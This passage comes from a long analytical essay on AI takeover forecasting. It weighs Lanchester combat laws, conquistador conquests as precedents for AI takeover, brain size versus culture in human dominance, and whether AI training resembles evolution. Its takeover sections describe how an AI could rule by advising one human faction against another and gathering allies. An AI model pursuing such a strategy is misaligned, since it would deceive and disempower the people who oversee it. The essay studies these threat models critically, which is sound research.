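*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records from those two much larger battles and found that several versions of the equations fit about equally well, but none fit particularly well. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence counts nine tests of the equations on historical data and says that none established the square law. He doesn't think they established the linear law either, though Johnson and MacKay read the evidence as closer to the linear law.

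The square law fails partly because the weaker side tries to avoid the conditions it describes. Johnson and MacKay compare two fights in Wyoming in which Sioux warriors outnumbered US soldiers by roughly 25 to 1. In 1866 about 2,000 warriors surrounded 81 soldiers and killed them all. In 1867 about 1,000 attacked a few dozen men behind a ring of wagons, and had to come up a ravine so narrow that those at the back could not shoot. The defenders held out for hours until the Sioux withdrew. Besides the better ground, they had new breech-loading rifles, which the soldiers in 1866 lacked.

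The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor reason to feel safe about an AI competing with people, because it assumes an open fight in which the larger side can use all its numbers, and a capable opponent would avoid such a fight. But the tests do not show that a small force usually wins. Numbers helped in nearly all the animal studies, and nobody has reliably worked out from human history how much skill makes up for a given disadvantage in numbers.

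### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Some forecasters think it would need that much strength, and therefore godlike technology.

| Leader | Own force | Opponents | What happened |
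|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men at landing, about 1,000 Spaniards at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Landed in 1519, took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor in 1532; Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer and more populous states around the Indian Ocean | Seized strategic ports for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 |

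Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doesn't think it can explain so much. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their opponents still killed some of them. In the Indian Ocean, some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did, although Portuguese ships and guns were probably better. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

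He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and taking ports along the African coast. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had also taken an emperor hostage, while the Incas had never dealt with such invaders. The conquerors won even while fighting one another. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him.

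Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with moderate advantages can occasionally conquer a large region, even if it starts with little knowledge of the place. By analogy, an AI might need to be only somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion. It might advise one human faction in its fight against another and end up as the real ruler.

The later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next fight. A force of 500 that doubled after every victory would pass 100,000 after eight. The initial strength of such a force is a poor guide to how far it can go, as long as people are willing to join it.

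### Allies, disease and the choice of cases

The most important objection is that the conquistadors did not win alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. The defenders numbered 80,000 to 300,000. This was a war between two large Mexican coalitions, one of which had Spanish leaders and some Spanish weapons, so it isn't evidence about whether 1,000 people can defeat 100,000.

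Historians give the allies similar weight. Matthew Restall, in his 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, calls the search for native allies a standard procedure of Spanish conquest. The Inca ruler Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, and Restall thinks he would probably have destroyed the Spanish force there without its Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 during the siege. The allies had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of Cortés's troops, wanted to bring down the Aztecs and kept a favoured status under Spanish rule.

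This is a strong objection to the idea that a small group can overpower a large one, but Kokotajlo can accept most of it. He says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. The Spaniards ended up ruling over their allies as well as their enemies, which is the outcome he fears from AI. The objection adds the condition that the population must be divided, with factions that would rather side with a stranger than with their neighbours.

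Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, objected that Old World diseases explained most of the conquerors' success. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s and led to the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even the death of 90% of the population would only have changed odds of 10,000 to 1 into 1,000 to 1. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command.

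Neither version fits Mexico very well. Cortés entered the capital and took the emperor hostage in late 1519, before smallpox reached the mainland. The Aztecs then drove him out, and the epidemic struck before he returned with a larger army. Estimates of a 90% population decline cover roughly a century of repeated epidemics, and most of those deaths came after the conquest. So Cortés did not need disease for his first success, though he may have needed it for his final one. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories. He should have kept it, since two of his three cases fit it.

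Kokotajlo also considers whether he selected only the successful cases. He replies that three conquerors from one small region within thirty years can hardly be a coincidence, and that he predicted a third case before he had heard of Afonso. His further claim that few such expeditions failed is harder to defend. When asked about failures in the later talk, he estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four of them survived. The Portuguese lost to Chinese fleets in 1521 and 1522.

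These failures don't refute the claim that small forces occasionally succeed, but they matter for estimating how often. They also suggest that the victims' political organisation made a difference. Spaniards who seized an emperor could give orders through his existing government, whereas the Maya had many small states and no single ruler to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

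Even the successes were less complete than the dates imply. Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish needed forty years to end Inca resistance. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his competitors. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that the Portuguese had no general military superiority in Asia. They did well at sea because the great land empires cared little about the sea, and on land the Portuguese deferred to them.

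Kokotajlo replies that full control matters less than the point after which the losers can no longer drive the invaders out. After that point they have been conquered, even if the worst comes decades later. This is the right measure for AI, but it shows that the conquests were slower than they first appear. Peru had not clearly reached that point in 1536, four years after the emperor's capture, and the large states around the Indian Ocean never reached it.

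### War over centuries

Single campaigns show what one lead can do before rivals respond, but over longer periods war looks more like the Red Queen's race. In 2013 the historian Peter Turchin and three colleagues simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 as a grid of squares 100 kilometres wide. Communities fought their neighbours, and military technology spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare. Where fighting was more intense, societies with institutions that took resources to maintain but held large populations together tended to absorb the others. The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared.

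This shows that war could have produced the pattern, but the fit is less impressive than it sounds because Turchin and colleagues built war's effect into the model. In 2022, Turchin and a larger team used a databank of past societies to compare 17 possible causes of social complexity. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

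The two studies suggest that organisation helps win wars, as do weapons and numbers. They also help explain why single inventions seldom gave anyone a permanent lead. Horses and iron spread, and the states that adopted them grew larger together. Competition among AI developers could follow the same course if they can copy one another's advances. It would be more like the conquest of Mexico if one developer could act on its lead before the others caught up.

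### Having a lead and gaining one

The conquests are good evidence that a group can come to rule a large part of the world without being more powerful than the rest of it, but they don't show how large an advantage the group needs. Because allies did most of the fighting, nobody can infer the value of one Spaniard from the results. Kokotajlo describes the conquistadors' advantage as "better but not that much better", even though it included steel, horses and ocean-going ships. An AI would also lack some things the conquistadors had, such as bodies and a distant king whose name impressed people. It would have to find humans willing to act for it, although it might be better at this than Cortés was.

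The cases contain even less information about takeoff. Cortés needed about two years to bring down the Aztec capital, but he arrived with steel, ships and methods of war that Europeans had taken many centuries to develop. Those two years measure how fast someone can use an existing lead, so they are not evidence that AI will improve quickly. *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* raises a related question of timing. An AI faction that waits before seizing power grows stronger, but another may move first. That choice depends on how fast each faction is improving, which we can't learn from the history of Mexico.

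The time it takes to gain a lead still affects how useful the lead is. When American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, Japanese weapons were far behind those of the West. Unlike the Aztecs, who had only two years between Cortés's arrival and their defeat, Japan had time to buy and copy what it lacked, and it defeated Russia in 1905.

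## Did better brains or shared culture make humans dominant?

Japan caught up with the West by learning from it, without any change in Japanese brains. If humans became dominant mostly through the same kind of learning, AI forecasters should expect ability to build up across many systems. If humans became dominant mostly because individual brains improved, one improved AI system might pull far ahead of the rest.

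The two explanations can also be combined. A small change in the brain might have made people just good enough at learning from one another for knowledge to start accumulating. That change would then explain why humans' rise began, but much less of how far it went.

### A larger primate brain

Textbooks long gave the human brain 100 billion neurons and ten times as many other cells. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that she asked senior neuroscientists where these figures came from, and none could cite a source. Her team had found a way to count the cells by turning brain tissue into a liquid full of loose nuclei, one from each cell, and counting the nuclei in small samples.

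Brain weight increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of animals. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons are also bigger. Among primates, it is only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kg, as much as a human's, would therefore have about 12 billion neurons, while a primate brain of that weight would have 93 billion. Humans have 86 billion on average, so in its number of cells, the human brain is typical of a primate brain its size.

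Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives chimpanzees 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, but these are predictions from the primate rule, not counts. If the predictions are right, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

Elephants complicate any simple link between neuron count and intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant may need them to control its trunk. Its cerebral cortex, which does much of the work of planning and reasoning in humans, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. Counts for the human cortex vary, but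 *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion, all well above the elephant's count.

Counting only the neurons in the cortex keeps the idea that neuron numbers matter, but it changes the original claim. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that intelligence depends on the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure elephants would rank well above humans. The cortex count may not explain human intelligence either. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different counting method, reported about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than in the human cortex.

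The finding that humans have a scaled-up primate brain still supports the chimpanzee argument, because it suggests that evolution reached human intelligence largely by adding more of the same parts. Herculano-Houzel conjectures that ability might grow much faster than the number of neurons, since neurons work in combination, and that crossing a threshold could produce what look like "jumps". But cell counts don't measure how the cells are connected. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with making sophisticated tools. Something other than the number of neurons must explain those tools, such as wiring or knowledge passed down by its ancestors.

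### Did hominin brains grow in jumps?

A skull preserves the volume of the brain it held, so fossils can show how brains grew as humans evolved. The volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The neuron figures come from *In the Light of Evolution*, and only the figure for living humans is a count.

| Species | Average brain volume | Neurons in the whole brain |
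|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 ml | 28 billion |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 27–35 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 ml | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | 76–90 billion |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 76–90 billion |
| Living humans | 1,330 ml | 86 billion |

A list of average brain sizes can hide growth within a species and make it look as if each new species arrived with a bigger brain. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 fossil brain volumes to separate growth within species from differences between species. Many fossils have uncertain dates, body weights or species names, so the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values, and on 1,000 possible family trees.

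They found that brains grew relative to body weight within each species over time, and grew faster in later species. This contradicts the older view that brains grew in brief bursts with long pauses between them. The main weakness is that the team had no individual body weight for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they drew one from the range for similar fossils. The result held under every alternative they tried, including different ways of estimating the missing weights.

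Tattersall and colleagues had argued that brain size grew episodically and irregularly, and that researchers see a smooth trend because they lump too many fossils into too few species. Part of this disagreement is about scale. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) points out that a weak but persistent pressure produces a series that looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. It describes one analysis that divides the record into two periods of growth and two of little change, with the first growth starting about 2 million years ago. In another, change within lineages accounts for 64% to 88% of the growth. Nobody has found a single jump in brain size large enough to explain how humans became dominant.

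Brain size could have increased gradually without the steady selection for intelligence that Yudkowsky's argument about returns assumes. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared the shapes of 87 fossil and recent skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution. For the main change in the braincase on the way to *Homo sapiens*, a model of random drift received 96% of the statistical support and steady selection less than 4%. They suggest that brains could grow once meat and cooking relaxed the limits on their energy use.

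That result should not count for too much. The method penalises complicated models, and with only six stages in the human line, it would have favoured steady selection only if the trend were very clear. Hubbe and Harvati also measured the outside of the skull. Tattersall and colleagues note that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, which would be a strange coincidence if drift alone were responsible. But Hubbe and Harvati's study does show how little the fossils reveal about why brains grew, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on why they grew as well as how their size changed over time.

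### Brains and tools kept different timetables

Brains and technology did not improve at about the same time, as they should have if better brains directly produced better technology. The first stone tools appeared before 2.8 million years ago, according to Tattersall and colleagues, and their makers' brains were hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brains then roughly doubled in size, while the number of steps needed to make a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago.

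Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted these steps in a 2024 study. Tools made between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later ones took up to 18. Paige and Perreault infer that cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, because one person could not be expected to invent the longer sequences. But their evidence covers only stone tools. People may have been improving wooden spears, nets or ways of finding food long before then without leaving any trace.

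The most recent period is even harder to explain by brain size. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. The skulls in Tattersall and colleagues' table average 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age and 1,330 ml today, a fall of about 11%. Our species invented writing, engines and rockets while its brains were shrinking or staying the same size.

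Brains could still have improved without getting bigger. *Homo sapiens* developed a rounder braincase than other hominins, which may reflect some reorganisation of the brain. Tattersall and colleagues think that people spontaneously invented language with brains that were already capable of it, and that modern thinking therefore departed from the long trend towards bigger brains. This fits the timeline, but it is hard to test because words and thoughts don't fossilise.

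### Children and apes

Comparing living species avoids some of these problems. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities or choosing a useful tool. Others involved social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

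Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tests right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. In one social test, a person showed how to pop open a tube with a reward inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to try to break the tube or pull the reward out with their teeth.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, rather than simply more intelligence of every kind, and that these skills later give them access to the knowledge in their culture. If so, the important improvement in the human brain was a greater ability to use culture.

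The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison was unfair. The children were tested by a member of their own species and had a parent beside them, while the apes had to read the intentions of a human stranger. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them and showed them things, so some of their social skill may come from culture. The similar scores on the physical problems are harder to dismiss, since those problems hardly favoured the apes. But those scores are only for toddlers, and human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning too. The test cannot show how much of that adult advantage comes from later brain growth and how much from teaching.

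### Copying what nobody could invent

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on a view many researchers used to hold, that only humans could learn from others something too difficult to work out alone.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a wooden ball inside and push the drawer shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained some chimpanzees to do it in front of the others, and 14 more learned how.

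Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar with bumblebees, whose brains have around a million neurons. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to reach sugar. No bee discovered this alone, even over 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. A third of the bees that watched these demonstrators learned both steps without the extra reward.

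Copying of this kind does not require a large brain. The results also support Kulveit's point that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, so this ability alone cannot explain why humans became dominant. But people designed both puzzles and taught the first animals to solve them. Neither experiment shows animals inventing something and then improving it.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing improvement. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. Only 1 of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it, and children who got further had usually received more help and instruction from other children.

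In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) accept that some animals accumulate improvements. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a piece of her mother's fungus to start her own garden, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become quite different from its wild relatives. Such systems eventually stop improving, but Morgan and Feldman see no such limit in human culture. They suggest that this is because people can plan long sequences with goals inside other goals. Someone who wants a bow must make a string, which first requires preparing sinew or plant fibre.

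According to this proposal, the decisive difference is in the individual brain after all, but it is useful mainly to a group with something to pass on. The proposal also fits the evidence from stone tools, since longer sequences of steps appear after 600,000 years ago. Its weakness is that open-endedness is hard to observe. Someone watching hominins make nearly the same handaxe for a million years would have said that their culture had reached its limit, and nobody can be sure that ours won't reach one.

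### Tasmania and the size of a population

If culture drives technology, larger populations should have more technology, because they have more people who might improve a skill and who can preserve it. Joseph Henrich argued this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using Tasmania as his main case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people once made bone tools and caught fish, but when Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians did neither and had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded.

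In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, so now and then someone does better than the model they copied. The average skill then changes each generation by

−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). This threshold is about 1,700 people when *α* is 8 times *β*, about 4,550 when it is 9 times, and about 12,400 when it is 10 times. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep getting better at an easy skill while slowly losing a harder one.

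The model also implies diminishing returns to population size. Because *N* appears only as a logarithm, doubling the population adds the same amount to each generation's progress whether it grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. Groups need to be large enough to keep what they know, but growth beyond that size brings proportionally much smaller benefits.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found some support for the idea that larger populations accumulate more technology. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Maxime Derex and colleagues found a similar effect in laboratory experiments in 2013. Players in groups of 2 to 16 learned to make a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and larger groups were better at keeping and improving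 these skills.

The evidence from hunter-gatherers is less favourable. In 2005 Mark Collard and colleagues compared 20 hunter-gatherer populations and found that their toolkits depended on how risky their food supply was, while population size made no clear difference. Dwight Read likewise argued that Tasmanian tools suited Tasmanian conditions. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and other fatty foods were easier to get. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that Henrich's model depends on doubtful assumptions about who learns from whom, and that estimates of ancient populations are too poor to test it.

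The critics have weakened the claim that population size controls technology in general, but it remains plausible that very small or isolated groups lose difficult skills, as happened in the experiments. The dispute matters less for the question of brains. One side attributes the simpler Tasmanian toolkit to isolation and the other to the environment, but neither attributes it to the Tasmanians' brains, so people with equally good brains can have very different technology.

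### What a large brain costs

Large brains would be common if they paid for themselves in most environments. *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the size of the animal. A human brain therefore needs

86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day

According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain accounts for 20–25% of the energy a human adult uses at rest, compared with about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. The share is much higher in childhood, at 87% in a newborn and 44% at the age of five, and other people have to provide most of the food a child needs to meet it.

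An ape that added 60 billion neurons would need another 360 kilocalories a day, and great apes already spend many hours feeding. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made the extra energy available, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. People learn to cook from each other, so if she is right, culture helped supply the energy for a larger brain. But cooking probably didn't start the brain's growth. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a cave used by hominins, at Wonderwerk in South Africa, are about a million years old, and brains had already been growing for a million years by then.

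The demands of birth, nursing and a long childhood help to explain why evolution has produced complex learning several times but a set of abilities as large as a human's only once. An AI doesn't face these demands, so they give little reason to think that greater intelligence would be of little use to it. AI has its own costs, but developers pay them for reasons unrelated to leaving offspring.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Studies of mass extinctions list small bodies, varied diets and wide geographic ranges among the traits that helped animals survive, but not intelligence. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but mammals with large brains are at greater risk of extinction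 because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly. Klotz also argues that only general intelligence creates threats to its own species' survival, such as nuclear war, so even a well-aligned AI could be dangerous.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a whole group of related species against a single one. It also considers only the survivors among animals without much intelligence, and leaves out trilobites, which were no more intelligent than horseshoe crabs and died out. The studies of mass extinctions are weak evidence too, since most of them did not measure intelligence, and no animal alive then could have prepared for an asteroid. Humans may not be the first organisms to endanger themselves. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and some geologists think this also helped freeze the planet.

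Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence is good for long-term survival. But survival is not the same as power, and a species that took over the planet and then destroyed itself would be an alarming precedent for AI even though it failed by Klotz's measure.

### How to divide the credit

If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, we can't divide the credit for human dominance between them. Suppose that technological ability is brain quality times accumulated knowledge, and that brain quality has grown 3-fold and knowledge 1,000-fold. Without the improvement in brains, two-thirds of today's ability would be missing. Without the growth in knowledge, 99.9% would be missing. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be each cause's share of the total.

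We can ask what happens when either brains or culture changes and the other stays the same. People with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of our species' history, and their descendants built cities without any known increase in brain size. Culture made nearly all of that difference. Apes raised in human surroundings show what happens when the culture is similar but the brain is different. The bonobo Kanzi learned to use a few hundred symbols and to strike sharp flakes from stones, but he never came close to learning what a human child does. Apes cannot make much use of human culture without a more human brain.

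The most reasonable conclusion is that better brains made an open-ended culture possible, and that this culture made humans dominant. This supports Vinding's objection to attributing the whole gap between chimpanzees and people today to differences between individual brains. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still has some force, because a modest change in the brain may have been enough to start such a culture.

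Neither better brains nor shared culture had to come first. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which each individual's energy is divided between brain, reproductive and other tissue, and a larger brain can learn more skills for getting food. Selection in the model acts directly only on fertility, and large brains evolve as a by-product. They reach human size if individuals who already know a lot still benefit from learning more. Culture could keep learning useful in this way, because there is always more to learn from other people. But smaller brains evolve when individuals can rely on the skills of others their own age.

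The model shows that brains and culture could have driven each other, but it doesn't come close to showing that they did. Several of its 26 parameters were chosen to fit the data. In the model, *Homo habilis* ends up with the right brain size, but only after unrealistic swings between about 400 and 1,000 grams, and Neanderthals reach their full brain size too early. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose comparing many such models with the fossils, which would be a fairer test than checking one.

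Better dates would also help, because they could show whether spurts of brain growth regularly followed advances in tools, which would make culture look more like the driver, or regularly preceded them, which would favor brains. The present record is too coarse to show the order, and stone tools preserve too little of what people knew.

Experiments with living apes could show how much of a barrier the brain is. Researchers could teach one group of chimpanzees to solve a puzzle that always rewards another step, let a second group learn from the first, and continue this way for many rounds. If the chimpanzees kept adding steps, the human advantage would owe less to the brain than Morgan and Feldman think. If the chimpanzees stopped after one or two steps while children continued, Morgan and Feldman's proposal would gain support.

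Genetics might show how suddenly the brain changed. Nearly all living people share some gene variants that Neanderthals lacked. If one or two of these have a large effect on the ability to learn long sequences, that would support the idea that a small change in the brain's design made the later advances possible. If hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect, that would suggest that brains and culture had been improving together for a long time.

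## Does AI training search for solutions the way evolution does?

Even with a complete list of the genes that set humans apart, forecasters would still have to decide what those genes correspond to in AI. They might correspond to the parameters of a neural network, which training adjusts, or to the program engineers write to train it. Which one forecasters choose largely determines whether the human leap looks like a warning.

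### Training as evolution, or as a lifetime

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it produces. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle new problems in almost any field.) When a developer trains a program to play Pac-Man, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the Pac-Man player is the inner one. In human history, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the workings of the brain were the inner one. Forecasters also need to consider a third level, the effects on the world, because smooth progress in either algorithm can have abrupt effects.

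On this description, gradient descent seems to play the role of natural selection. But Byrnes prefers to compare training to one person's learning between birth and adulthood, and engineers to natural selection.

| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| The genome | The network's parameters | The code that builds and trains the network |
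| Learning within a lifetime | What the system works out in use | Gradient descent |
| What people achieve | What the system achieves | What the system achieves |

If training is like evolution, gradient descent might produce a system that learns in use far faster than gradient descent can improve it, a scenario Soares calls the sharp left turn. Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, calls evolution a bad analogy for training and compares training to learning within a lifetime instead. On that view, gradient descent is already the fast learning process. Ability could still jump, but only because of something else, such as a better learning algorithm.

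Byrnes expects engineers to design that algorithm. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aircraft. Automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, because a computer can test them millions of times. Learning algorithms are fairly simple in principle but very slow to run. If the algorithm had to learn about the world from scratch in each trial, a trial might take months, and the search would gain only dozens of bits of information. That is enough to choose a few settings, such as the number of layers in a network, but probably not to design a new learning algorithm. The Darwin Gödel Machine is consistent with this, because it improved the code around a language model without changing the model itself.

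Byrnes allowed for one exception, which is that gradient descent might produce a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and can keep extending it by methods its programmers do not understand. He thought this unlikely, partly because training would have to reward the system for learning even though it could often succeed by already knowing the answer. He thought GPT-3 only partly fit this description. The reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied come closer, because they work through a problem at length while their parameters stay fixed. But such a model loses what it works out when the task ends unless someone keeps a record, which limits how far it can build on its own discoveries.

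*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a later suggestion by Byrnes that borrows from both comparisons. In his story, an intelligent designer called "Ev" sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. AI developers are rarely away for long, and they can stop a system that behaves oddly. The story would fit AI better if developers left systems to learn by themselves for long periods, so developers partly determine how well it fits.

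### How fast selection stores information

The amount of information in the human genome that is new since the split from chimpanzees gives some idea of how large a change in design the human leap required. Biologists measure this information in bits, where one bit is a choice that halves the possibilities. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children. If the population is to stay level, only two of the 16 can go on to reproduce, so selection supplies

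log₂(16 / 2) = 3 bits

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the geneticist Motoo Kimura among the first to treat selection as a way of gaining information. In 1961, Kimura put the limit on this gain at 1 bit per generation, assuming a population that doubles in each generation and then loses half its members.

J. B. S. Haldane had counted the cost in deaths four years earlier. Suppose a share *p* of a population has a better gene variant, and everyone else has an extra chance *s* of dying before they reproduce. The extra deaths in each generation are *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and *p* rises by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*). If *p* starts at *p*₀, the total number of deaths, as a multiple of the population, is

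∫ *s*(1 − *p*) d*t* = ∫ d*p* / *p* = ln(1 / *p*₀)

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because with a weaker advantage fewer animals die per generation but the variant takes longer to spread. For a variant that starts as one copy in 10,000, the deaths add up to about nine times the population. Haldane took 30 times as typical, since some variants are harder to spread. At that figure, if a tenth of each generation died because they lacked the variant, each replacement would take 300 generations.

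But the death of one animal with five bad variants can count towards five replacements. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay modelled this with genomes of *G* bits, each either good or bad, where fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If each child copies one parent, apart from mutations, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If children mix the genomes of two parents, which biologists call recombination, it gains of the order of √*G* bits per generation.

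The square root comes from the spread of fitness. Among random genomes, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √*G* / 2, and the fitter half is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting that half therefore gains 0.4√*G* good bits, or 4,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Without recombination, the descendants of the fittest soon resemble one another, so selection has little variation to act on. Recombination maintains the spread by combining good bits from different parents in their children.

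Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, objects that genes do not simply add up. One missing enzyme can stop a whole chain of reactions, and the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together. His example is a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each step needs about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so selection stores only

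40 / 1,300 = 0.03 bits per generation

His example covers a single trait whose steps must happen in sequence, so it cannot show how much information selection stores across the whole genome at once. But it is a good reason to doubt that selection could build a complicated new organ at close to MacKay's rate.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that does not require genes to add up. They compare the probability of each outcome with selection, *ψ*, and without it, *φ*:

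*D* = Σ *ψ* × log₂(*ψ* / *φ*)

If selection guarantees one particular letter of DNA at a place where all four were equally likely, *D* is 2 bits. Their limit is

gain in *D* per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child. *C* is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies. It equals 1 bit if half the population leaves no offspring and the rest reproduce equally. Hledík and colleagues explain that the early limits, which left out *N*, hold when selection is very strong, because much of the selection then makes a variant spread faster instead of changing which variant takes over. Weak selection on many sites is far more efficient. In one simulation, 1,000 sites carried only 0.088 bits each, but together they shifted a trait far from where chance would have left it.

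To apply these limits to the human line, we assume 25 years per generation, which gives 240,000 generations in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees. The genome has 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits since the split | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
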